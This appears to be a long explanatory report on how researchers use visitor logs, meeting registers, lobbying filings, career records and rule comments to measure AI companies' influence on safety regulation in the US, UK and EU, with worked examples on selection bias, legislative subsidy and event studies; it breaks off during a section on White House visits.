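# Measuring AI Industry Influence on Government with Access and Lobbying Data

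## The public records, and what it means to influence a rule

Researchers who study corporate influence on government rarely see the conversations in which it happens. They rely instead on public records of who visited or met officials, how much was spent on lobbying, where lobbyists used to work, and what companies wrote to agencies that were drafting rules. Political scientists, economists and campaign groups have long used these records to study established industries like banking. They now also use them to study the companies that build artificial intelligence, while the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom decide what those companies must do to keep their products safe.

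Suppose an AI company meets a minister in October, when the minister's department has a draft bill that would require developers to let outside experts test their most powerful models before release. In April the government publishes the bill, and the testing is now voluntary. A public register proves that the meeting took place, and the two texts prove that the bill changed, but these records don't show whether the meeting caused the change.

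### Influence, access and capture

Influence is the difference between the decision a government took and the one it would have taken without the company's efforts. In the invented case, it is the difference between voluntary testing and what the bill would have contained if the company had stayed away. If the finance ministry had already insisted on voluntary testing, the company had no influence. If the minister had meant to drop testing altogether and the company persuaded him to keep a voluntary version, the company made the bill stricter, but anyone who compared only the two drafts would conclude that it had weakened the bill. A company can also have a great deal of influence that comparing drafts won't reveal, because the duty it opposed never reached a draft.

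The definition counts only what the company does. A minister may soften a bill because he fears that the company will build its data centres abroad, even though nobody from the company has raised the matter. Political scientists call this structural power. It falls outside the definition of influence used here, and it does not appear in any register.

Access is contact with an official who takes part in a decision, such as a meeting or a call, whether or not it changes anything. Registers and visitor logs record access. Lobbying, in ordinary speech, is any attempt to persuade government, but the legal definition is narrower. In the United States, the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a "covered official" on a client's behalf about subjects the law lists. Covered officials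 include members of Congress, their staff, the president and senior political appointees. Lobbying activities also include the research and planning behind those contacts.

Regulatory capture is a much stronger claim than influence. It means the regulated industry, by its own action, has turned regulation from the public interest to the industry's interest. To establish it, a researcher has to show influence and also show that the result served the public worse, which depends on a judgement about what the public needed. If the company in the invented case persuaded the minister that the proposed tests measured nothing useful, and it was right, that would be influence but not capture. This is a real possibility, because AI companies know more about their own models than any ministry does.

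### Why the order of events proves little

The counterfactual is the decision the government would have made without the meeting. Researchers can't observe it and can only estimate it, usually from similar decisions made without a meeting, and the estimate is less reliable when those decisions are less similar.

Companies that get meetings usually already differ from companies that do not, a problem called selection. Suppose a researcher scores finished rules from 0 (no duties) to 10 (very strict). Rules whose target companies met the minister average 4, and rules whose target companies did not average 7. Meetings may not explain the whole three-point gap, because ministers mostly meet large companies, and rules that bind large companies also face resistance from trade officials, foreign governments and members of parliament with a local employer to protect. If the rules whose target companies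 met the minister would have averaged 5 without any meetings, two of the three points come from selection and one from influence.

Statisticians write the same thing as an identity. Let Y₁ be the strictness of a rule if the meeting happens, Y₀ its strictness if it does not, and E the average over a group of rules:

E[Y₁ | met] − E[Y₀ | not met] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | met] + (E[Y₀ | met] − E[Y₀ | not met])

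The left side is the gap that the records show, 4 − 7 = −3. The first term on the right is influence, 4 − 5 = −1, and the bracket is selection, 5 − 7 = −2. Both terms on the right depend on the 5, which no record contains. It could just as easily have been 8, in which case meetings would have taken off four points and the simple comparison would understate the companies' influence.

An 8 is plausible when companies ask for meetings because a harsh rule is coming. This is reverse causation, because the policy threat causes the lobbying, and the two rise together even if the lobbying changes nothing. Reverse causation can also start with the minister, who may have settled on voluntary testing in September and invited the company in October to help write the code.

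Recent American figures fit this pattern. In October 2026, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reported a third-quarter spike in spending amid bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) likewise reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, spent more in half a year than in all of 2025 as regulatory moves in Washington threatened the industry. By contrast, *Generative Influence*, from the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that a surge in AI lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Both accounts could be true, since the threat of regulation can bring out lobbyists who then defeat it. But Public Citizen's conclusion needs an estimate of what Congress would have passed without the lobbyists,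 which a count of lobbyists cannot provide.

Better evidence would come from comparing companies when chance decided which of them got a meeting. If a sudden parliamentary vote cancelled half of a minister's appointments one week, and the companies that lost their meetings later faced stricter rules than those that kept them, it would be hard to attribute the difference to selection. Such accidents are rare, and the registers do not list cancelled meetings. Without such a case, a researcher can look for signs that a meeting influenced a rule, such as a civil servant's note that the minister changed his mind afterwards, or the company's own wording in the published bill.

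### Which rules count as AI safety regulation

AI safety regulation means laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, report the results and any serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and misuse. It also includes laws that would block such requirements, because a federal law that forbids American states to regulate AI can remove a developer's legal duty just as a repeal would.

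The main American proposals of 2026 combine new federal rules for AI companies with limits on state laws. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws, put a duty of care on AI firms and let the government stop the release of unsafe models.

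This complicates any measure of influence, because a company that lobbies for the House draft may want the audits, the freeze on state laws, or the bargain between them. To give the draft a rule score like the one above, a researcher has to decide whether federal audits outweigh lost state protections. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

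The term excludes copyright, children's online safety, chip exports and data centre permits. These issues still matter for the measurement because companies raise them in the same meetings and list them on the same forms.

### Visitor logs

A visitor log records who came to a government building, when, and whom they came to see. The best known comes from the White House's Worker and Visitor Entry System, or WAVES. Staff submit a visitor's details before the appointment, and the Secret Service uses them to clear the visitor at the gate. The system exists for security. In 2013 the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, complained that it was not designed for disclosure and that officials could easily avoid it, according to the trade magazine Government Technology.

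No statute requires a president to publish the White House visitor log, and the Obama administration was the first to do it. Its policy, announced in September 2009, was to release records monthly once they were 90 to 120 days old, starting with those created after 15 September (White House, 2009). The first Trump administration stopped publishing the log. The Biden administration resumed publication, starting with appointments from noon on 20 January 2021 and leaving out purely personal guests and a few sensitive meetings. The second Trump administration has declined to publish. Some offices in the White House complex are agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents, so their logs can be released even when the president's are not. For example, the Office of Management and Budget (2019), which prepares the president's budget and reviews draft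 regulations, released its log for August 2019 after removing 313 records under the Act's exemptions.

The Clinton Library's *White House Worker and Visitor Entry System* explains the columns in the visitor logs, which record the visitor's name, the person who requested the meeting, the person who typed in the request, the building and room, the scheduled time, and the arrival and departure times. The 2019 release adds the date staff made the appointment and the total number of people in the party. No column lists the visitor's employer, so to find an AI company in a log, a researcher has to start with a list of its executives and lobbyists, search for each name, and rule out other people who share it.

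### Meeting registers

A meeting register is a published list of an official's meetings with outside organisations. It names the organisation, which a visitor log does not.

In the United Kingdom the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers, requires departments to publish ministers' external meetings every quarter, a practice that dates from 2010. Each department compiles its own return. Until July 2026 the one that mattered most for AI came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). This row is from the return of DSIT (2026) for October to December 2025:

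| Minister | Date | Name of individual or organisation | Purpose of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanishka Narayan | 14/10/2025 | OpenAI | To discuss AI Regulation and AI Infrastructure. |

The record contains only those four fields, and the last one, the purpose, is informative by the standards of the series. For a meeting on 30 July 2025 between Anthropic and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, DSIT gave the purpose as "Meeting to discuss AI." Many of Narayan's other rows in late 2025 refer only to the UK's AI ecosystem. No row lists who came from the company, how long the meeting lasted, or what either side asked for.

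Some of that is in other documents. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) used internal government papers to describe a meeting on 10 February between Kyle, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and two of the company's policy staff. They discussed digital government and a planned digital wallet. People can also use register entries to make freedom of information requests. In April 2025 a requester listed several of Kyle's meetings from the published returns, and two months later DSIT (2025) released part of the material, including briefings written for the meetings.

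DSIT published a parallel list for its most senior civil servants with the same four fields (DSIT, 2026), and issued quarterly returns of ministers' gifts, hospitality and travel alongside the meetings. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, DSIT's work then went to other departments, while AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, moved to the Cabinet Office. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that Narayan moved there too, as AI minister. This breaks the series, so anyone following his meetings will now have to combine two departments' returns.

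The European Union's system covers more officials. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, has published the meetings of commissioners, their advisers and its most senior managers since late 2014. It widened the rule in December 2024, according to Kergueno's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026), written for the campaign group Transparency International EU. More than 1,400 Commission officials may now meet lobbyists only if they are on the EU's Transparency Register, a database of organisations that seek to influence EU policy, and they must publish the meetings with minutes. Members of the European Parliament and their assistants must also publish their meetings, though they may meet unregistered lobbyists. Each organisation's register entry lists its category, declared country, resources and fields of interest, so a researcher can link a Commission meeting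 to the size and type of the organisation involved. The minutes are the larger gain for studying influence, since British returns give no more detail than the subject of the meeting.

### Lobbying filings

In the United States, companies and lobbying firms report their own lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires them to register once they pass certain thresholds of time and money, and then to file reports on Form LD-2. A 2007 amendment made these reports quarterly and electronic from 2008. Filers submit them jointly to the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*, the two offices publish the reports and refer false filings to the US attorney in Washington. They cannot enforce the law themselves.

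The form numbers its lines, as a *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed by Stacey Scholl, for a client introducing a new AI platform, shows. The table sets the main lines beside what Anthropic (2026) entered for January to March 2026:

| Line | What the form asks for | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 13 | A lobbying firm's income from the client, or an organisation's own lobbying expenses, to the nearest $10,000 | $1,560,000 in expenses |
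| 15 | General issue area, by code | Computer industry, science and technology, defense |
| 16 | Specific lobbying issues | Bills, a rule, budget items and general topics, among them AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" |
| 17 | Houses of Congress and federal agencies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office |
| 18 | Names of lobbyists, with past government posts | Seven people, three with past posts |

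Anthropic filed its lobbying report on 20 April, the last day allowed. Its three issue codes each have their own page, but the text under the first two is identical and the third mostly repeats it. The report gives only one total, $1.56 million, so readers can't tell how much went on safety rules and how much on military procurement, energy or health care, all of which appear in the same block of text. The form also has no line for the company's position, so a company that wants a stricter rule can file the same words as one that wants no rule.

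The amount of detail varies by filer. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), covering the last quarter of 2025, lists its issues under the computer industry code as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". cainhillier's Cambridge AI Safety Hub blog post, *Feeling the Elephant*, found issues grouped together in the same way in a 2024 report on work for Microsoft. The post adds that an LD-2 does not identify the members of Congress or staff whom the lobbyists spoke to. Line 17 gives only the name of the institution.

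### Career records

Researchers assemble lobbyists' career histories themselves, because governments do not publish them as a single dataset. In the United States, their main official source is line 18 of the LD-2, where lobbyists must declare any covered government post they held in the past 20 years. Anthropic's filing lists three people with past posts. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, after more than a decade on one senator's staff. Another was deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026, the first month of the quarter the filing covers.

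The news organisation ProPublica collects these entries in a searchable database, which lists an OpenAI lobbyist who previously worked for Senator Martin Heinrich in both the House and the Senate. The database matches people by name, so someone may appear twice if their name is spelled differently in two filings. To trace moves from companies into government, researchers rely on LinkedIn profiles, press releases and officials' financial disclosures. The UK and the EU publish some decisions on the jobs that ministers and senior officials take after leaving office.

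### Comments on draft rules

When a US agency wants to make a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires it to publish a proposal and invite comments from anyone. The agency keeps the proposal and the comments in a public file called a docket, and since 2003 the website Regulations.gov has put many dockets online. The entry for a comment includes the docket number, the date, the commenter's name and organisation where given, and the full text. Companies write comments to change a rule, so unlike a meeting register, the comments contain the request itself, sometimes with replacement wording.

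Dockets connect to the other records. Anthropic's filing lists docket BIS-2025-0001, for a Commerce Department rule on exports of advanced AI chips, so a reader can go from the spending report to the rule's file. Some agencies also list meetings on their rules. The Federal Reserve's *Communications with the Public* gives the organisation, date and type of contact for meetings on bank supervision, with a document attached to nearly every entry. One entry, from 19 April 2024, shows the asset manager BlackRock attending with BGR Group, a lobbying firm.

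The European Commission posts feedback on its drafts on a public website. British departments run consultations too, but often publish a summary instead of the individual responses. Bills in Congress have no docket of public comments, so there is none for the American proposals to audit AI developers and block unsafe models.

| Record | Question it can answer directly |
|---|---|
| Visitor log | Who entered the building, when, and to see whom? |
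| Meeting register | Which organisation met which minister or official, on what date, and on what declared subject? |
| Lobbying filing | About how much did a company spend on lobbying in a quarter, on which issues, before which institutions, and through which lobbyists? |
| Career record | Which government posts did a company's lobbyists or staff hold, and when? |
| Comments on a draft rule | What did a company ask the agency to change in a published proposal? |

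## Four ways of reading the records

Campaign groups would count Kanishka Narayan's October 2025 meeting with OpenAI as another case of a company getting a minister's attention. Many political scientists would reply that the company may have met a minister who already agreed with it. Economists would compare what happened to OpenAI with what happened to a similar company that had no meeting. Other scholars would say the register matters little, because companies do most to shape policy before anyone schedules a meeting.

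### Lopsided access as evidence of sway

Watchdog groups reason that officials have little time and limited technical knowledge, so they depend on outsiders to tell them about AI. Most of the outsiders who reach them work for companies, which often want lighter rules than the public does. So when nearly all the contact comes from companies, and the rules then turn out light or never appear, the watchdogs conclude that the contact is probably part of the reason.

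Public Citizen searched US House lobbying filings from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres. The number of lobbyists reporting at least one of these subjects rose from 1,332 in 2022 (11% of all federal lobbyists) to 3,570 in 2025 (26%). Because one lobbyist often works for several clients, Public Citizen also counted lobbyist-client pairs. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the 6,110 pairs in 2025. Public Citizen contrasts these figures with years of polls in which voters want AI regulated, and with the lack of regulation from Congress.

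Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* covers the last months of negotiation over the EU's AI Act in 2023. Corporate interests accounted for 66% of that year's meetings on the Act with members of the European Parliament, and 86% of those with senior Commission officials. Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed proposed changes. The group judged that the lobbying was succeeding, because negotiators had agreed to let companies assess for themselves whether a system was high-risk, and large member states wanted to leave the most advanced models unregulated. The Act passed in 2024 with duties on those models. The companies may still have weakened those duties, but the meeting counts can't show whether they did.

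Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, makes a more careful case. Lobby organisations held 5,813 published meetings with the Commission between December 2024 and early April 2025, only 16% of them with civil society groups. Kergueno concedes that access is not the same as impact on legislation, but argues that officials who seldom hear from non-corporate groups lose useful information and that the imbalance could lead to capture. This risk can exist even if no particular rule has changed.

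How much a lopsided count proves depends on how often the count would be lopsided if companies had no influence. Companies would still have more staff, more money and more at stake than anyone else, which could give them more access. Suppose access is lopsided on 95 of every 100 policies that companies influenced and on 90 of every 100 that they did not. Someone who began with even odds that companies had influenced a policy should then raise that probability only to 51% (95 ÷ 185) after learning that access was lopsided. If access were lopsided on only 30 of every 100 uninfluenced policies, the probability would rise to 76% (95 ÷ 125). Estimating the rate for uninfluenced policies requires data on policies where companies had no influence, which a count of AI meetings does not provide.

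The American count also covers much more than safety rules. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51, more than Amazon. Public Citizen acknowledges that these people lobby on many other issues and that a keyword search misses filings that use vaguer terms like "energy infrastructure".

The watchdogs' reading would be less convincing if rules were just as light where companies and their critics had equal access, or if the side with the most lobbyists kept losing. Public Citizen's footnotes include one such loss. In 2025, when AI lobbying was at a record high, Senator Ted Cruz failed to get a ban on state AI regulation through Congress, and President Trump turned to an executive order instead. One failure is weak evidence, especially since the AI companies were not united behind the ban.

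### Activity without influence

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why people spend so little on American politics if policy is for sale. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) illustrates the question with a 1985 House vote on the sugar subsidy. An earlier study had implied that sugar producers' campaign contributions turned a 203 to 210 defeat into a 267 to 146 win. The producers gave about $192,000 and apparently saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for each dollar contributed.

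They argue that such a return cannot be real. If it were, companies that already gave would give more, and others would join them until the return fell to an ordinary level. Neither has happened. American companies can form political action committees (PACs), which collect donations from their managers and pass them to candidates. At the time, a PAC could give a candidate $10,000 per election cycle, but only 4% of PAC contributions came near that limit, and 40% of the 500 largest companies had no PAC. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions buy little policy. They also think that the some 21 million individuals who gave most of the money, about $115 each, did so for much the same reasons that people give to charity.

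The article is mainly about campaign contributions, but companies spend much more on lobbying. In 1997 and 1998 interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what they gave through PACs. Ansolabehere and colleagues infer that the groups think lobbying matters more, but the researchers found surprisingly little evidence that lobbying changes policy. Tullock's puzzle implies that companies would lobby more if the returns were high, and on AI they have. According to Public Citizen, the number of clients lobbying on AI rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025. But companies would also have hired lobbyists if they feared new rules.

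*What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (Ansolabehere 2013) describes an exception that may fit AI. In this extreme case, many politicians compete for the support of one firm, which can then change legislation at very little cost. Many governments want investment from a handful of AI developers, which puts those developers closer to this case than sugar growers are.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) began with a different puzzle. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes no sense if their job is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbyists give these allies free help, such as policy analysis, drafting, and information on how other members will vote. Legislators need the help because they care about many issues, have few staff, and must work to get anything into a law. In this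 account, lobbying lets legislators do more without changing what they want.

Suppose a senator's office has 40 hours a week, which it divides between an AI bill (A hours) and all other issues (O hours). Hall and Deardorff write down a general formula for how much the office values each division of its time. With their measure of willingness to trade one issue for another set to a convenient value, it becomes

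U = (√O + √(wA))²

where w is the weight the senator gives to the AI bill. The office does best when it spends a share w/(w + p) of its time on the bill, where p is the office time needed to get one hour of work done on it. Without a lobbyist, p is 1. A strong ally, with w = 1, spends half the time on the bill, or 20 hours. A weak ally, with w = 1/3, spends a quarter, or 10 hours.

Now a lobbyist gives each office 12 hours of free work, for example by writing a speech on the bill that the senator was going to give anyway. The strong ally's office now effectively has 52 hours and again spends half on the bill. The bill gets only 6 more hours, because the staff spend the other 6 on other issues.

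The result changes if the help depends on the office's own effort. Suppose the lobbyist adds half an hour for every hour the staff spend on the bill. An hour of work on the bill then takes only 40 minutes of the office's time, so p falls to 2/3. The strong ally now spends 24 of its own hours on the bill and the lobbyist adds 12, while other issues lose 4 hours.

| Lobbyist's offer | Strong ally: hours on AI bill | Strong ally: hours on other issues | Weak ally: hours on AI bill | Weak ally: hours on other issues |
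|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 12 free hours | 26 | 26 | 13 | 39 |
| Half an hour for every hour of staff time | 36 | 16 | 20 | about 27 |

Hall and Deardorff think the last row is closer to real lobbying, because a lobbyist, unlike a senator, can't introduce an amendment. They predict that lobbyists will go mostly to their strongest allies and leave opponents alone. They expect lobbyists to try to change minds only when a legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt.

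The prediction about the strongest allies is less certain than the others. It follows directly when the help is free, since 12 hours of help produce 6 extra hours from the strong ally and 3 from the weak one. With matched help, the strong ally still adds more work to the bill, 16 hours compared with 10 for the weak ally. But the weak ally uses fewer than 7 of the lobbyist's hours, so each hour spent on the weak ally achieves slightly more. Which ally is the better target per hour depends on how readily an office will trade one issue for another.

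A researcher who checked only the senator's votes would find that the lobbyist had changed nothing, because the senator supported the bill all along. Political scientists who accept the model therefore do not assume that everyone on a long list of meetings was persuaded. But the bill got 16 more hours of work, and if an amendment passed because of them, the company had influence even though nobody changed their mind. Hall and Deardorff make this point and warn that studies of votes will understate the effect of lobbying. They also point out that other issues get less attention. The 4 hours those issues lost would have helped someone, and neither the senator nor the staff is likely to know whom.

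The same logic can apply to agencies. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists subsidise legislators who challenge an agency's decisions. An AI company that wants a softer rule could therefore help a friendly senator press the agency, and this help would not appear in the agency's list of meetings with companies.

A fair comparison in which companies that lobbied still earned returns far above those on ordinary investments would count heavily against the idea that the records show mostly activity. So would evidence that lobbyists regularly win over legislators who had been undecided or opposed.

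### Comparing like with like

Many economists and quantitative political scientists agree that raw counts are misleading, but they still think researchers can measure influence. They compare companies that had access with companies that didn't but would otherwise have fared the same on average. Ideally, an accident, a deadline or a sudden resignation decided which companies had access.

Research on campaign money shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, scores House members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. Ansolabehere and colleagues studied these scores from 1978 to 1994 and found that, after allowing for party and how each district votes, members with $60,000 more in corporate contributions scored about 2 points higher. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, which removes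 lasting differences between politicians, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The original gap had arisen mostly because companies gave to politicians who already voted their way.

Comparing members with themselves does not always settle whether contributions matter. Ansolabehere and colleagues mention two other studies that did this and reached opposite conclusions.

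Event studies apply the same idea to share prices. Researchers use past data to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then measure how far they depart from that pattern around a meeting or an announcement. If a company's shares would normally rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but they rise 1.7%, the abnormal return is 0.5%, or $5 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang used this method on corporate visits to the White House, and Brian Libgober used it on banks' meetings with the Federal Reserve. The method measures what investors expect a company to gain, which could be a lighter rule, a government contract or early news of a policy. It doesn't work for companies whose shares don't trade.

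Safety rules raise a further problem because they usually bind every large developer. If OpenAI persuades a minister to make testing voluntary, its rivals benefit too. A researcher who compared OpenAI with a rival that had no meeting would find no difference and could wrongly conclude that the meeting achieved nothing. Comparing whole laws or countries would avoid this, but few AI safety laws exist yet.

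This approach deserves less confidence if well-designed studies of the same question keep disagreeing, or if the answer changes whenever researchers choose a different reasonable comparison group.

### Influence that leaves no record

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that their colleagues missed half of how power works by studying only the decisions governments openly made. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called the missing half nondecision-making, which means limiting a government's choices to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

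Suppose a ministry is choosing between voluntary tests and light compulsory ones for advanced AI models. It never considers licensing developers, because an industry report two years earlier persuaded most people that licensing was unworkable. The register may show every meeting about the tests, but the most important influence was the report, which came out before any of them.

Bachrach and Baratz also discuss a "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it will accept can get all of them passed without having any power over Congress. Similarly, a company that asks only for what ministers already intend to do will have a high success rate without influencing them.

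Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan and concluded that the more the public cares about an issue, the less business can dominate its rules. He calls bargaining over issues that few voters follow "quiet politics". On those issues managers succeed through their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, which he thinks matter more than campaign donations. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that governments often hand technical questions to expert committees, which tilt towards business because firms appoint many of the experts.

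Governments also depend on companies for jobs and investment. Culpepper, drawing on work by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan, describes this structural power as mutual dependence. Irish governments of every party had to consider what Silicon Valley firms wanted, while the firms relied on Ireland to defend its low taxes in the EU. Hungary also needed foreign investment, but it courted German carmakers while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks. Dependence therefore does not give every business an advantage, and it becomes influence only when a company uses it, for example by telling a minister that it might build elsewhere.

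The argument against relying on the registers is that they miss the influence that matters most. A government can choose only from the options it has considered, using the knowledge it has, and companies help to supply both. Officials also anticipate what important investors will accept. The registers record none of this, so a short list of meetings is weak evidence of how much power a company has. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives this argument some support, since AI policy experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of its 17 interviews.

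Culpepper's finding also implies that companies should find it hard to control whether governments regulate AI at all, because voters now care about it. They should have more influence over technical questions, such as which tests count or how much computing power brings a model under a rule, because few voters follow those.

The political scientist Geoffrey Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz had confused somebody secretly keeping an issue off the agenda with a general bias in politics that keeps it off. Only the first could be influence by a company. People who believe in hidden influence may also treat a lack of evidence as proof that companies hide it well.

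Bachrach and Baratz thought observers could infer people's motives by studying their behaviour closely, much as courts infer intent. Internal papers would help with this. If a ministry's early notes showed that officials had considered licences and rejected them for reasons that industry had not influenced, the claim that the option was suppressed would be wrong in that case. Culpepper's claim would be weaker if companies did just as well on issues that had been front-page news for months.

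### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people often misdiagnose capture. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, has three parts: there must be a public interest to measure against, regulation must move away from it and towards the industry's interest "consistently or repeatedly", and this must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

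The public interest is the hardest of these to define, because a company and its critics will both claim to represent it. Carpenter, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, suggests using the laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. If Congress tells an agency to keep a product safe and the agency repeatedly favours the manufacturer, a researcher can compare the agency's decisions with the law. This works for the EU, where officials now apply an AI Act with stated aims. It is harder to do in Washington, where the main proposals on testing advanced models are still drafts and companies are lobbying over the content of the law.

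A rule that matches a company's wishes does not meet this standard by itself. Other parts of government may have wanted the same rule, or the public may have lost nothing by it.

Long lists of requests make matches even less informative. If a company asks for 100 changes, and ministers adopt 25 but would have made 20 of those anyway, the company influenced five, while a researcher who counts matches will report 25. Even the five would not show capture unless they harmed the public and formed part of a pattern.

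Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, and Carpenter describes a spectrum from weak to strong. But scholars who think the important influence is hidden could fairly object to their standard, which requires proof of intent. That proof is usually in private emails, so a researcher who insists on it will avoid many false accusations but miss some real cases. Failing to prove capture therefore doesn't show that regulators are independent.

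### Five disputes about facts

People who read the records differently disagree partly about democracy, and about how much private access to ministers is acceptable in itself. No data can settle that. But they also disagree about five matters of fact:

1. **Whether meetings pay.** Watchdogs expect companies that get meetings to do better because of them. Hall and Deardorff would expect few officials to change their minds, but more effort from those who already agreed.
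2. **Whether money buys outcomes.** Public Citizen links the growth in AI lobbying to the lack of federal rules. Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that campaign money buys much, and Frank Baumgartner and colleagues have tested whether the better-funded side wins lobbying fights in Washington.
3. **Whether moving staff carry influence.** A former official may bring a company useful contacts, or only knowledge of how government works, which it could get elsewhere.
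4. **Whether requests reach the text.** A company's wording may appear in a final rule because officials adopted it, or because they had already decided on something similar.
5. **Whether the missing records would change the picture.** Culpepper's work suggests that companies gain most where few people are watching. But unrecorded contacts also include lobbying that failed and private conversations with the companies' critics, so a fuller record would not necessarily make the companies look more powerful.

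## Do meetings with officials pay off?

Researchers who test whether meetings pay off often look at share prices, because investors react within days, while a rule can take years to write. If investors expect a meeting to bring a company a contract or a lighter rule, they should pay more for its shares.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates what a company's shares would have done without the meeting. Researchers collect the company's daily returns (the percentage change in its share price from one day to the next) over a period before the meeting, and use them to fit the market model:

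Rₜ = α + βMₜ + εₜ

Rₜ is the company's return on day t, and Mₜ is the market's return, usually measured by an index. α is the company's average return on days when the market doesn't move, β is how far its shares usually move when the market moves by 1%, and εₜ is the part of the return the model doesn't explain. Biguri and Stahl (2024), in *Who Pays a Visit to Brussels*, fit their model to the period from 200 to 20 days before each meeting, so that the meeting can't distort the estimates. Their model includes three factors besides the market return, one of which is company size.

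The abnormal return on a given day is the actual return minus the model's prediction:

ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + βMₜ)

Adding up the abnormal returns over several days around the meeting gives the cumulative abnormal return.

In this example with invented numbers, a publicly traded AI company has α = 0.02% and β = 1.3, estimated from past data. Its chief executive meets a minister on a Wednesday, and a researcher measures the company's share returns for that whole week.

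| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.50% | 0.67% | 0.70% | 0.03% |
| Tuesday | −0.40% | −0.50% | −0.30% | 0.20% |
| Wednesday (meeting) | 1.00% | 1.32% | 1.80% | 0.48% |
| Thursday | 0.20% | 0.28% | 0.25% | −0.03% |
| Friday | −0.60% | −0.76% | −0.70% | 0.06% |
| Sum | 0.70% | 1.01% | 1.75% | 0.74% |

The shares rose 1.75% that week, but the model predicted 1.01%, so the cumulative abnormal return is 0.74%. If the company is worth $200 billion, that is about $1.5 billion.

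One such result means very little. If the company's abnormal returns typically vary by 1.5 percentage points a day, they will vary by about 3.4 points over five days (1.5 × √5), so a gain of 0.74% is not unusual. Researchers therefore average over many meetings. If the meetings are unrelated, averaging over 2,401 of them makes the noise 49 times smaller than for a single meeting (√2,401 = 49). The noise shrinks less if many of the executives came to the same event on the same day.

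Averaging doesn't remove the effect of good news that reaches a whole industry. Suppose a court threw out a copyright claim against every AI developer on that Wednesday, and a similar company that had no meeting gained 0.50%. Only the remaining 0.24% could then come from the meeting. Researchers therefore look for comparison companies, and their estimates depend on which ones they choose.

Researchers also have to choose how many days to count. If they start on the day of the meeting, they miss any gain from news that leaked earlier, but every extra day brings in more unrelated news.

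### Visits to the Obama White House

In the best-known study of this kind, *All the President's Friends*, Brown and Huang (2020) matched names in the White House visitor logs for 2009 to 2015 with top executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. They found 2,401 meetings between these executives and federal officials. In a typical year, about 11% of the companies had an executive visit the White House, and those companies made up about 40% of the sample's total market value.

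From one day before a meeting to ten days after it, the visiting company's shares gained an average of 0.38% more than the model predicted. This excess gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama's presidential campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27% for the others.

A company might ask for a meeting just as its business is picking up, and its shares would then rise whether or not the meeting took place. Brown and Huang checked for this by looking at cancelled visits. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they reported no significant abnormal return around those visits, which suggests that the meetings themselves mattered. The test helps only if cancellations were close to accidental. An executive may cancel because the company's plans have fallen through, which would also hold down the share price. There were also probably far fewer cancelled visits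 than completed ones, so a real gain could be hard to detect.

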